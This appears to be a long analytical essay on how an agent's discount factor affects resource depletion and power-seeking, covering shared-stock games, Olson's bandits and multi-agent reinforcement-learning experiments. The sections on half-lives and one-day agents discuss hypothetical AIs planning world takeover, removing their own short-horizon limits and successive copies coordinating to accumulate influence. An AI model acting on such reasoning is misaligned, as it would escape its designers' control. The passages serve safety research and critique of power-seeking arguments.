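The agent with γ = 0.5 uses half of its unit in its first step and only about 1.11 units in total, however long it runs. The agent with γ = 0.99 uses only 0.01 units in its first step, but its holdings grow by 8.9% per step, and its total use passes the other agent's near step 28. From about step 46, it uses more in a single step than the impatient agent used in its first, even though its intensity is still 1% of its holdings per step.

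Holdings grow over time only if γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.909. An agent with γ just below this value slowly uses up its holdings, which is why the agent with γ = 0.9 has 0.37 units left after 100 steps.

The example assumes that the agent can always find more to invest in. If the world contained 1,000 units, the agent with γ = 0.99 would hold all of them after about 81 steps. Whether this harms anyone else depends on where the growth comes from, since building solar panels in a desert takes less from other people than buying up farmland. The case for short horizons is about agents that keep accumulating in this way. Measuring only intensity would rank the two agents in the wrong order, because the one that ends up with nothing would appear to use resources fifty times as intensively as the one that ends up holding everything.

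### A stock twenty steps away

Demski's claim that harm rises and then falls as the horizon shortens can be tested with a stock that an agent doesn't yet hold. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from Demski. A renewable stock will be worth 1,000 units when the agent reaches it. Reaching it takes 20 steps and uses 1 unit now. After that, whatever the agent leaves in the stock grows by 2% per step. The agent has linear utility and can take as much as it likes at once.

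The agent gives up the unit only if 1,000γ<sup>20</sup> is more than 1, which requires γ above about 0.71. Once it reaches the stock, it lets the stock keep growing only if 1.02γ is more than 1, which requires γ above about 0.98. A sole owner spares a species under the same condition. If γ is between those values, the agent goes to the stock and uses all of it in one step.

So an agent with γ = 0.6 leaves the stock alone because it never reaches it, agents with γ = 0.75 and γ = 0.95 destroy it, and an agent with γ = 0.99 reaches it and preserves it. If harm means a depleted stock, this is the pattern Demski described. If harm includes people losing control of the stock, the patient agent does harm too, and its control is acceptable only because Demski assumes it has the right goals.

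The effective horizon is a poor guide here to which projects the agent will start. At γ = 0.71 it is about 3.4 steps, yet the agent will start a project that takes 20, because the prize is a thousand times the cost, which is enough to offset the discounting. With a prize of a million units, the agent would start the project at any γ above about 0.50.

A more capable agent might need fewer steps to reach the stock.

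| Steps needed to reach the stock | Lowest γ at which the agent goes for it |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.001 |

The upper end of the range stays at 0.98 because it depends on how fast the stock grows, not on the agent's skill. Greater capability therefore widens the range of discount factors at which the agent destroys the stock, almost entirely by extending its lower end. A designer who chose γ = 0.5 after testing an agent that needed 20 steps would have a wide margin of safety, but it would disappear once a better model could do the same job in 5.

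An agent with a hard cut-off after 10 steps never sets out for a resource 20 steps away, however large the reward. But it will reach a resource 5 steps away and take everything before its window closes, so the designer still has to know how long the fastest route takes.

All of this assumes linear utility. If each extra unit is worth less to the agent than the last, the prize is worth less than 1,000 times what the agent gives up to reach it, so only a more patient agent would set out. The agent would also spread its use of the stock over several steps, as in the growth example.

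### Half-lives and takeover

One LessWrong contributor proposed using discounting in this way to make early AI systems safe to test. The AI's *half-life of utility*, the delay after which a reward counts half as much, would be much shorter than a person's. In the contributor's example, an AI that only wants to make paperclips could start a plan for world domination with a ten-minute phone call, but the plan would take half a year, so it makes paperclips the ordinary way. Developers could lengthen the half-life gradually as they became more confident in the system.

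The contributor also roughly estimated how short the half-life must be to deter takeover. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> grams. Adding a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed puts the gain from takeover at about 10<sup>30</sup>, or roughly 2<sup>100</sup>, paperclips. After 100 half-lives, that gain is worth about as much as one paperclip now, so an AI should not attempt takeover if its fastest route would take longer. This rules out plans longer than 100 seconds if the half-life is one second, or longer than about three months if it is a day.

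The forum post *two stupid ai alignment ideas* uses a similar idea to get an AI to reveal its bad intentions. A steeply discounting AI that could convert the world into paperclips next week would rather reveal those intentions today in exchange for 10 paperclips. If a week is too long, the post suggests raising the discount rate. It also suggests a utility function that falls off as the AI gets more paperclips. On the estimate above, a takeover that needs a week would be worth less than 10 paperclips today if the half-life were shorter than about 1.7 hours.

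The threshold of 100 half-lives rises if the agent has to give up less than one paperclip to start the plan. If it gives up a thousandth of a paperclip, it would accept about 10 more half-lives of delay. A commenter pointed out that if it gives up nothing, it will start the plan whatever its half-life. This is a serious gap for software, since a program might send one extra message with almost no effect on its main task.

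The prize could also be larger than the Earth. The same commenter worried about an AI that saw a tiny chance of making vastly more paperclips, for example by sending them back in time. A one-in-a-million chance lowers the value of a prize by only as much as about 20 half-lives of discounting, while raising the prize from 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>60</sup> offsets about 100 more half-lives. The commenter suggested fixes including a utility function that stops rising at 10 paperclips and a penalty for having a large effect on the world. The cap removes the reason for takeover more directly than discounting does, because no prize would be worth more than 10.

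Another participant expected that a capable AI would treat the short half-life as an obstacle and remove it. The contributor replied that the discounting is part of what the AI wants, so an AI that cares about results now would gain nothing now by making itself more patient. This answer works for a constant half-life, where the agent's later preferences agree with its current ones. It is weaker for hyperbolic discounting, because the agent wants its future self to be more patient than that self will want to be, which gives it a reason to change its own settings.

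None of this protects what the AI can reach within seconds. One commenter imagined it throwing a brick at someone because it wanted to throw one, without caring where the brick would land two seconds later.

### Power as a by-product

The half-life argument assumes that the agent has to sacrifice something now to become more powerful later. A commenter on the proposal objected that an AI could still become powerful through a series of short plans, if each plan that produces the most paperclips in the next few minutes also happens to increase the AI's power.

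Suppose an AI with γ = 0 runs a workshop, and its best move at every step is to take over a neighbouring machine and use it immediately. It keeps each machine afterwards, although it gives no weight to that. If its capacity grows by 10% per step, the workshop is about 117 times as large after 50 steps, the same size a patient agent would reach with the same moves. In the growth example, by contrast, the agent can grow only by leaving units unused, so an agent with γ = 0 uses everything on the first step.

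The commenter thought that an AI is safer if it can use its power for only one purpose at a time and its power grows more slowly than it discounts future utility. An agent with linear utility gives up output now for more power only if its power doubles in less time than its half-life, the time in which its weight on future utility halves. Power that grows 10% per step doubles in about 7.3 steps, so an agent with a shorter half-life doesn't invest. A half-life of 7.3 steps corresponds to a γ of about 0.909, the same threshold as for growing holdings.

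The same rule applies to the distant stock. Turning 1 unit into 1,000 over 20 steps means average growth of about 41% per step, so the agent pursues it only if its γ is above 1/1.41, or 0.71. A designer can therefore estimate the doubling time of the best available investment, whether it is a mine, a company or a stolen data centre, and keep the agent's discounting half-life well below it. But the rule doesn't cover power the agent gains as a by-product of its ordinary work, and I know of no estimate of how often agents gain power this way.

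### Power-seeking theorems

The models above all specify what the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to show that the details of the goal often don't matter, because gaining power helps with most goals. They represent the world as a set of states, with moves between them and a reward attached to each state. An agent's power in a state s is

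POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random numbers.

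In their theorems, Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the other.

Turner and colleagues' results differ in how patient the agent must be. Some hold for every γ from 0 to 1, but only if the options after one action contain an exact copy of the options after the other, including the timing. They describe this condition as hard to satisfy. The results that apply to many ordinary environments, such as the finding that most reward functions favour staying alive in Pac-Man, are for γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Because power changes smoothly with γ, an action that gains more power at γ = 1 also gains more at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues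 left open whether such actions also tend to be optimal at those values. They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

At γ = 0 the agent looks only at the reward of the next state, so the number of options beyond it makes no difference. In a small example, an agent can either shut down for good or walk through a waiting room into a hall with 100 rooms, where it can stay in whichever room it likes. All rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the hall 50% of the time with γ = 0, about 75% with γ = 0.5, 94% with γ = 0.9 and 99% with γ = 1.

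With ten waiting rooms in a row, the figure stays at about 50% for γ = 0.5, falls to 67% for γ = 0.9, and is still 94% for γ = 0.99. Impatience therefore weakens the incentive to reach distant options much more than nearby ones, as it did with the stock twenty steps away.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened one of the results for perfectly patient agents (γ = 1), but didn't extend it to impatient ones. In a small environment with a shutdown state and three other places where the agent could stay, they raised the lower bound on the proportion of reassignments that favour avoiding shutdown from one-half to three-quarters. They suggested that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

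Discounting is also different from limited foresight. An agent that can plan only a few steps ahead but cares about the distant future may gather money and influence because they are likely to be useful for whatever comes next. Shortening an agent's planning range without changing what it values could therefore make it gather more of both.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts that the theorems support fears of an AI takeover, whatever the value of γ. He argues that the danger requires agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues proved weaker results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to help people or save whales.

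He also constructs a counterexample by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in the other rooms, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, at every discount factor. If real agents would do that, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they would recognise Dreamland as shutdown with more states, counting states is not a reliable way to predict their behaviour.

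Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reassigned versions of them. The number of reassignments that favour avoiding shutdown matters only if training could easily have produced those values instead, which Thorstad thinks is implausible for a capable system with reasonable, if imperfect, training. By analogy, he argues, a person who helps an old lady across the street could have committed many crimes instead, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that their own results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also give an example in which the action that gains more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because gaining it requires a detour.

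An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), raised similar objections to a 2015 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that deals with resources directly. Their agent moves resources between regions of the universe and maximises its total utility over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. It strips a region it is indifferent to whenever this yields resources it can use better elsewhere. It also strips a region it cares about when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad replied that designers could simply give the region where people live a large weight in the agent's utility function.

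The model describes an agent that is perfectly patient up to a hard cut-off, which affects whether stripping a region is worthwhile. A region is safe from an agent with a ten-step window if the agent would need 20 steps to recover the resources used to reach it. A neighboring region where the agent recovers those resources immediately is at risk whatever the window length, unless the agent cares about that region.

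Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim that patient agents will gather resources whatever their goals. They don't affect the examples of the mine, the growing holdings and the stock twenty steps away, where the agent's goal is to use the resource and the only question is whether it will wait. But they reduce the expected benefit of shortening an agent's horizon. If a well-trained patient agent would not have tried to take over anything, making it impatient prevents little and may still lead it to run down the resources it already has.

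## Theory of several agents, or successive agents, on one resource

Patient agents can also run down a stock quickly if other agents draw on it too. Someone who leaves a fish in a shared lake gains nothing by waiting if a neighbour catches it first. A stock that falls fast may therefore have impatient users, or patient users who expect others to take what they leave. The remedies differ, because lengthening an agent's horizon doesn't stop others from taking what it leaves.

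### The shared-stock game

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two parties who fish the same population and whose catches determine how many fish there will be later. Each has logarithmic utility and cares only about its own catch. The fish in the model regrow, but the calculation is simplest for a stock that doesn't.

Suppose N users share such a stock and each of the others takes a share s of it at every step. They leave the fraction 1 − (N−1)s for the remaining user, who is then in the position of a sole owner whose holdings shrink by that factor each step. A sole owner with logarithmic utility uses the share 1−γ of what is available, however fast the holdings grow or shrink. If all users behave alike, then s = (1−γ)(1 − (N−1)s), which gives

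s = (1−γ) / (N − (N−1)γ)

This share is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no user gains by taking a different share while the others keep to it. The total taken per step is N times s.

| Discount factor γ | One user | Two users together | Four users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 80% |

With four users and γ = 0.9, each takes about 7.7% of the stock per step. If one user leaves a unit in the stock, the other three take 23% of it at the next step, and discounting reduces the remaining 0.77 to about 0.69. Rivalry therefore has the same effect as greater impatience, and the four together use the stock at the same rate as a sole owner with γ of about 0.69. The record of the stock alone would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

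Dividing the stock would distinguish the four users from the sole owner with γ = 0.69. If each of the four gets a private quarter, their total use drops from 31% to 10% per step, whereas the sole owner would still use 31% of every quarter. The table also shows that rivals have the largest proportional effect when users are patient. Adding three users nearly quadruples the rate of use at γ = 0.99 but raises it by only 60% at γ = 0.5, where impatience alone already causes most of the use.

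If the stock regrows by a fixed percentage per step, the shares stay the same. With γ = 0.9, a sole owner's stock survives if it grows by more than about 11% per step. The threshold rises to about 22% with two users and 44% with four. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) makes a similar comparison for two users, but its equations for the two cases are swapped.

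### Rivalry without impatience

With logarithmic utility, the formula gives a share of zero at γ = 1, so rivals who don't discount would leave the stock alone. This is a peculiarity of the logarithm. *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2015) finds that perfectly patient users can still deplete a fixed stock when σ is below 1, meaning that extra units lose value more slowly than with the logarithm. By the paper's equations, two users with γ = 1 and σ = 1/3 each take 38% of the stock per step, or 76% together.

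They also proved that, for identical users who don't value the future above the present, total use rises with the number of users and falls as they become more patient. The designer of a patient agent therefore can't count on its patience to limit total use when other agents share the resource.

Amir and Nannerup separate the causes differently, holding patience and the number of users fixed and changing only what the users can react to. In one version, both users commit at the start to a full list of future catches. If one user leaves a unit, the other won't take it, because their catches are already settled, and together they follow the sole owner's plan. In the other version, each user decides at every step after seeing the stock. With a non-renewable stock of 100 units and γ = 0.9, the committed users take 5 units each on the first step and the reacting users take about 9 each.

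They suggest that a regulator could use this by making users submit catch plans for a whole period and penalising those who depart from them. If the others keep to their plans, no single user gains by breaking its own. The result holds only if the stock changes predictably and one user's sales don't lower another's price, so it fits a metered resource better than an ocean fishery.

Users who remember the past can restrain one another without a regulator. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) applies this idea to the fishery of Levhari and Mirman. The users agree on a slow pace, and if anyone takes more, everyone returns permanently to the competitive shares. For a fixed stock and logarithmic utility, this threat can hold any number of users to the sole owner's pace if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. Below that, the gain from cheating today outweighs the loss from later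 competition. An agent that counts only the present step can't be deterred, so impatience does extra harm when the stock is shared, because it rules out such agreements.

### When shared use leaves the stock intact

In Levhari and Mirman's fishery, two rivals reduce the stock but don't exhaust it. Suppose the stock is measured as a fraction of its maximum and regrows each year to the square root of whatever the users leave. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a sole owner keeps the stock at 45% of the maximum, and two rivals keep it at 29%.

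Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, showed that rival users need not over-exploit a stock even when their decisions depend only on its current size, which rules out punishing past behaviour. In one example the users under-exploit it. Akao and Sorger (2012) describe such a case, in which the stock settles above the level that would be best for the users jointly. Several users without an agreement therefore don't necessarily deplete a stock, though Dutta and Sundaram also proved that the users' payoffs are always below the best available.

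Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Sorger found that it is an equilibrium for everyone to harvest at full capacity until nothing is left if users are sufficiently impatient, sufficiently numerous, or able to harvest sufficiently fast. Users are always impatient enough when their discount rate is at or above the stock's fastest growth rate, which is also the point at which a sole owner with linear utility would exhaust the stock.

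Part of the difference comes from how the stock grows. If a stock regrows to its square root, its growth rate rises without limit as the stock nears zero. The growth rate therefore exceeds any discount rate when the stock is small enough, and users with logarithmic utility never drive the stock to extinction. Sorger's stocks have a finite maximum growth rate, which a high enough discount rate can exceed.

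The rest of the difference arises because both results are about what *can* happen. A game may have several equilibria. Sorger gives an example with three users, a discount rate of 10%, and a stock that grows at a rate of 100% when small. Emptying the stock at top speed is an equilibrium, and so are infinitely many less intensive patterns of use that leave it at a positive level below 35% of its maximum. The jointly best level is 45% of the maximum. The article version, *Markov-perfect Nash equilibria in a class of resource games* (Sorger, 1998), adds that some equilibria come arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the users expect each other to do, which the model doesn't determine.

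In another of Sorger's examples, two users have the same discount rate of 10%, but the stock grows at only 20% when small. Racing to extinction is then not an equilibrium, but it becomes one if their discount rate rises to 20% or if a third user with a 10% discount rate joins them. Since either change can make racing an equilibrium, seeing a lake emptied at top speed is weak evidence about its users' horizons.

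### Groups of mixed patience

Real users rarely share one discount factor. On an open stock with logarithmic utility, each user takes a share 1−γ of what the others leave, where γ is its own discount factor. If one user has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ = 0.5, the patient one takes 5% of the stock per step and the impatient one takes 47%. Together they take more than half the stock at every step, even though the patient user takes only about half of what it would take alone.

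Mitra and Sorger proved that, between two users who differ only in patience, the less patient one always takes more. In a mixed population of AI agents sharing a pool of money or computing power, one agent that discounts the future steeply can cancel out the others' restraint and leave them worse off for it.

Which agents determine the rate of extraction depends on how the resource is owned. In *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, Borissov and Pakhnin (2016) model a growing economy that uses up a fixed resource, with agents who have logarithmic utility and different discount factors. Under private ownership, agents can save by holding part of the resource. The less patient agents run down their savings, and eventually only the most patient save. The economy then extracts the share 1−γ per step, where γ is the discount factor of the most patient agents.

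Under public ownership, the government divides the income equally and the agents vote on each period's extraction rate. Every agent prefers 1−γ for its own γ, whatever it expects of later votes, so the agent with the median discount factor wins. Their model leaves out open access, but the shared-stock game supplies the comparison. For three agents with γ = 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5, the long-run rates are:

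| Arrangement | Whose patience counts | Share extracted per step |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | The most patient agent's | 1% |
| Majority vote | The median agent's | 10% |
| Open access | Everyone's, mostly the least patient agent's | 53% |

Open access is worse than handing the whole stock to the least patient of the three, who would use 50% per step.

In Borissov and Pakhnin's model, faster extraction also lowers long-run growth, because a resource that shrinks faster is a greater drag on output. If capital earns 30% of output and the resource 10%, the economy's growth factor is about 1.3% lower per step under the vote than under private ownership. But they note that private ownership concentrates wealth in the hands of the most patient, and if the resulting inequality makes people more impatient or wastes output on keeping order, the economy can grow faster under public ownership.

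### One-day agents deployed every day

If the owner of a one-day agent deploys a new copy every morning, the copies draw on the same stock one after another. A participant in the discussion of the one-day proposal argued that such copies have a reason to coordinate, because today's copy makes more money if yesterday's copy set up a profitable trade for it. A series of one-day agents could then seek power much as a long-lived agent would. The participant added that the owner could prevent this by deploying a different agent each day, but would give up the gains from coordination.

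Another participant answered that the game theory doesn't work, because the first day's copy is graded only on the first day. It has no reason to help the second day's copy, which can't help it in return.

The first participant then turned from what a copy would choose to what training would select. One agent might maximise its one-day return, while another behaves as if it had a ten-day horizon and expected a new copy of itself each morning. Averaged over, say, 100 days, the second agent will have the higher *one-day* return because it benefits from what its predecessors left. Training that rewards one-day returns might therefore produce the second agent.

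The opponent replied that a copy can look at what its predecessor left, take it, and leave nothing, since the predecessor can no longer withdraw the benefit. The first participant answered that a copy that did this would be the one-day maximiser again. The cooperative agent acts cooperatively without needing to reason its way to cooperation.

Suppose a stock holds 100 units on the first morning, and whatever a copy of the agent leaves grows by 10% overnight. Taking everything yields 100 units on the first day and nothing afterwards, an average of 1 per day over 100 days. Taking only the units above 100 yields nothing on the first day and 10 on each later day, an average of 9.9.

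If training runs each policy for the full 100 days, with every copy inheriting the stock that the last one left, and keeps the policy with the higher average, the restrained policy wins by a factor of ten. But if training refills the stock to 100 units every morning, the greedy policy earns 100 a day and the restrained one earns nothing. The greedy policy also wins if training doesn't refill the stock but credits each action only with that day's reward, because on any morning taking 110 units beats taking 10. The argument for coordination therefore depends on a training process that compares whole policies over many days and carries the state of the world over from each day to the next.

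A third participant proposed a score that would cancel the advantage by comparing a policy's return with the best return any newcomer could get in the world the policy creates. The restrained policy keeps 110 units available every morning and takes 10, while a newcomer could take all 110, so it scores 100 below the best. The greedy policy leaves an empty world in which nobody can earn anything, so it scores zero, the best possible score. The participant also noticed that a policy could exploit this score by setting traps that punish any successor for departing from it. Such a policy would score well and still act over the long term, though the participant thought this very hard or impossible for an agent that can only trade stocks.

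The other way copies could coordinate is through how they make decisions. An agent that counts only the effects its action causes will take everything, because it can't change what yesterday's copy did. Some decision theories instead tell an agent to treat identical copies as making one joint choice, and the first participant granted that cooperation is rational only under such theories. Even then, today's copy can already see that the stock is there, so it must show restraint after it has benefited from the restraint of earlier copies. Nobody in the exchange tested any of this on a trained agent. The objection looks right for a copy that reasons causally about its own day, but training across days might still make restraint a habit.

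Both outcomes have drawbacks for the owner. Copies that don't coordinate strip what they can reach, though they build up little. Copies that coordinate preserve the stock, but for the same reason they would also accumulate influence, which the one-day limit no longer prevents.

Cave's threats of punishment can't deter one-day copies, because a copy that took too much shuts down before anyone can punish it. Overlapping the agents' lifetimes might help. In *Common-Property Resource Use and Outside Options*, Tarui modelled generations of users who share a resource for part of their lives, and found conditions under which self-interested users sustain efficient use. Agents that ran for two days, with a new one starting each day, would be in a similar position, because each would spend its second day alongside a successor that could respond to what it did on its first. They would have to care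 about both days, which would make them slightly less short-sighted than the original proposal intended.

### Roving and stationary bandits

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) describes the same two causes of depletion in politics. Roving bandits take everything they find, because whatever they leave will go to the next band. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so soon there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better by taking a regular share as tax, and even by paying for order and public works that raise production. The settled bandit's extent is larger than any roving band's, and his intensity is lower.

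Keeping out rivals isn't enough, though. Olson argued that a ruler who expects to lose power soon will confiscate property as a roving bandit would. Suppose the subjects' property is worth 100 and brings in 5 a year in tax. Without discounting, a ruler who expects to last more than 20 years gets more by taxing it, and one who expects to last 10 years gets more by seizing it. The second ruler has no rivals during those 10 years, so the loss to his subjects comes entirely from his short horizon.

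Olson thought that subjects of a monarchy had reason to want an agreed line of succession, partly because a king who cares about his heir's prospects looks further ahead. The case for coordinated copies is similar, except that training would have to give them the concern for successors that inheritance gives a king. The drawback is also the same, since a dynasty that spares the country's wealth also keeps control of it.

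## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can choose how patient a reinforcement-learning agent is by setting its discount factor, γ, which they cannot do for a king or a fishing firm. Trained agents could therefore test the theory directly, but few researchers have used them that way. Most experiments in which a stock can run out keep γ fixed, and the experiments that vary γ use resources that always regenerate. Papers in this field also tend to call γ the "discount rate", so an agent with a "discount rate" of 0.99 is patient.

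### Patience and conflict

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that trained pairs of agents on two games in a small grid world. In the first, Gathering, players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back a fixed number of steps after it is taken. Players can also fire a beam that removes an opponent from the game for a set time after two hits. Hits carry no reward or penalty for either player. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the default discount factor γ was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

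The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired the beam while both players were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often otherwise. When the researchers varied the discount factor γ, agents that discounted future rewards less were more aggressive.

Leibo and colleagues think this happened because removing a rival benefits an agent only later. Suppose an agent gives up 2 apples now to chase and hit the rival, then collects an extra 0.2 apples per step for 25 steps, starting at the tenth step, for a total gain of 5 apples. An agent with γ = 0.99 values that gain at about 4 apples and attacks, while an agent with γ = 0.9 values it at about 0.6 and keeps picking. The effect of γ vanished where apples were very abundant, because one agent couldn't collect them as fast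 as they grew back and so gained nothing from being alone.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and both earn more if they are close together when it is captured. The study measured defection by how often a wolf captured the prey alone. As in Gathering, agents that discounted future rewards less defected more. Leibo and colleagues explain this result only for Gathering. It is harder to explain in Wolfpack, where one might expect a patient wolf to wait for its partner.

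The Gathering result supports the case for short horizons, but only on how much of a resource an agent brings within its reach. An agent that removes its rival can reach more of the apples, and the impatient agents removed rivals less. The experiment can't show whether they would also have used up a stock faster, because the apples grow back however many the agents take.

The agents' behavior depended on their capability as well as their patience. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. They hunted alone less often in Wolfpack, where coordinating is harder to learn than hunting alone.

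### Patience and thoroughness

The closest test of intensity is *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), which put a single agent in a simulated field with two patches. A patch pays 1/30 of a point on the first step, and the payment falls by about 1% with each further step the agent spends there. The other patch refills completely as soon as the agent enters it, but the agent earns nothing while it travels. The study trained twelve agents, three at each of four values of the discount factor γ, in episodes of 3,600 steps.

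An agent that doesn't discount future reward does best by leaving a patch when its reward per step falls below the agent's average over the whole episode. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem. A discounting agent should stay longer, because reward from the next patch comes only after the journey. The trained agents stayed about 122 steps on average, 16 more than is best without discounting, and those with a higher discount factor (γ) came closer to that benchmark. The fitted slope implies that raising γ by 0.01 cuts the overstay by about 28 steps, give or take 10. When Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving time using each agent's own γ, the difference was under one step and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

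So in this task, impatient agents used each patch more thoroughly, by about as much as theory predicts. The following figures apply the same theory to a wider range of γ. They are calculations for the experiment's patches with a journey of 58 steps, roughly the average in the experiment, and not results from trained agents.

| Discount factor γ | Steps spent in each patch | Share of the patch taken | Visits per episode | Total taken, in full patches |
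|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 60% | 24.1 | 14.4 |
| 0.99 | 118 | 69% | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| 0.95 | 315 | 96% | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 620 | 99.8% | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 strips each patch almost bare but takes about a third as much in total as the most patient agent, because it rarely sets out for a new patch. The table supports both sides of the argument about short horizons, and which matters more depends on whether stripped patches recover. In this environment they refill at once, so stripping them takes the agent extra time but does no lasting damage. If they stayed bare, the agent with γ = 0.9 would ruin five patches, while the most patient agent would leave 40% of each patch it visited.

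### Stocks that can run out

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used a similar grid world in which apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability of 10% per step if more than four apples remain within two squares, 5% if three or four remain, 1% if one or two remain, and 0% if none remain. An area that the agents pick clean stays empty until the episode ends, after about 1,000 steps.

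A lone agent with γ = 0.99 learned to harvest sustainably on a small map where an agent moving at random sometimes took every apple. Only a patient enough agent gains from such restraint, though Perolat and colleagues argue that a lone agent could always improve on a depleting strategy by being more sustainable. Suppose one apple is left, with five empty spots around it that together regrow 0.05 apples per step. The last apple is then like a stock that grows by 5% per step, and a sole owner with linear reward leaves it unharvested only if γ is above about 0.95. The researchers didn't train a lone agent with γ below that value.

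A group with the same γ did much worse at first. For about 900 episodes the agents picked apples badly, and apples stayed plentiful. Once they learned to pick well, the apples were gone by about step 500. At the worst point, the agents collected less than half as much as when they had moved at random. Since the lone agent was equally patient, rivalry caused the group's worse results, not a short horizon.

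The stock recovered after about 1,500 episodes because the agents learned to use a beam that removed others for 25 steps, which left fewer of them picking at any moment. In a version where only one of twelve agents had the beam, that agent drove the others out of a territory and harvested it sustainably, much like Olson's stationary bandit, while the others generally emptied the rest of the map. If patience makes agents more willing to attack, as in Gathering, it might protect a shared stock by leading one agent to exclude the others and deplete the stock less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

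Perolat and colleagues mixed players with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 in one experiment, but they reported it only as a chart in the appendix and drew no conclusion from it. The chart plots the players' average returns, so it can indicate which type earned more but not how many apples were left.

Short-sighted users don't always destroy a stock, and a simulated fishery makes the limits exact. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, let N agents choose a fishing effort between 0 and 1 at each step. If all of them fish at full effort, they catch the share N/(2S) of the stock, where S is the level at which the stock settles without fishing. Full effort is what agents choose if they care only about the current step. The researchers derived two thresholds for it:

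- Limit of immediate depletion: S = N/2
- Limit of sustainable harvesting: S = (N/2) × e<sup>r</sup>/(e<sup>r</sup> − 1)

Here r is the growth rate. At or below the lower limit, the agents empty the stock in one step. Above the upper limit, the stock survives full effort indefinitely. With ten agents and r = 1, the limits are 5 and 7.9 units, and at the upper limit the agents take 63% of the stock every step. The stock can withstand such heavy fishing because, in this model, a depleted stock can multiply by up to 2.7 per step.

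However, a stock that barely survives full effort yields little. With S = 8, just above the upper limit, full effort holds the stock at about 0.4 units and the catch at about 0.26 per step. A restrained group could catch about 2.6 per step from the same fishery.

Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 64 agents with the discount factor γ fixed at 0.99, in episodes of up to 500 steps. Each agent saw only its own last effort and reward. Without a shared signal, groups of 32 and 64 avoided depletion only where full effort would have been survivable anyway, and even then every agent fished at two-thirds of full effort or more. These patient agents therefore behaved much as agents with γ = 0 would have. When the researchers showed all the agents the same meaningless repeating number, such as a day of the week, the agents learned to take turns, and a group of eight sustained stocks well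 below the limit of immediate depletion. Because γ didn't vary, the experiment can't show how much worse impatient agents would have done.

Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, come closer to isolating the effect of patience because they compare the best policies for agents with different degrees of it. At each step, a single agent harvests nothing, 80% or 120% of the largest amount the stock can regrow in a step. If the stock falls to its lowest state, the harvest earns only a tenth of its usual reward. The trained agents all had a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, but Barfuss and Mann also calculated the average reward under the best policy for that γ and under the best policy for an agent that doesn't discount.

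With six possible stock levels, the policy for γ = 0.9 earned about 21% less per step than the patient policy. With seven levels it earned the same, and with eight or nine about 2% less. The same γ can reduce reward in one fishery but not in a slightly different one, presumably because it matters only where it changes which harvest looks best. The comparison is of reward, not leftover stock, and the model has a floor that keeps the stock from disappearing permanently.

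### Depletion by agents that learn badly

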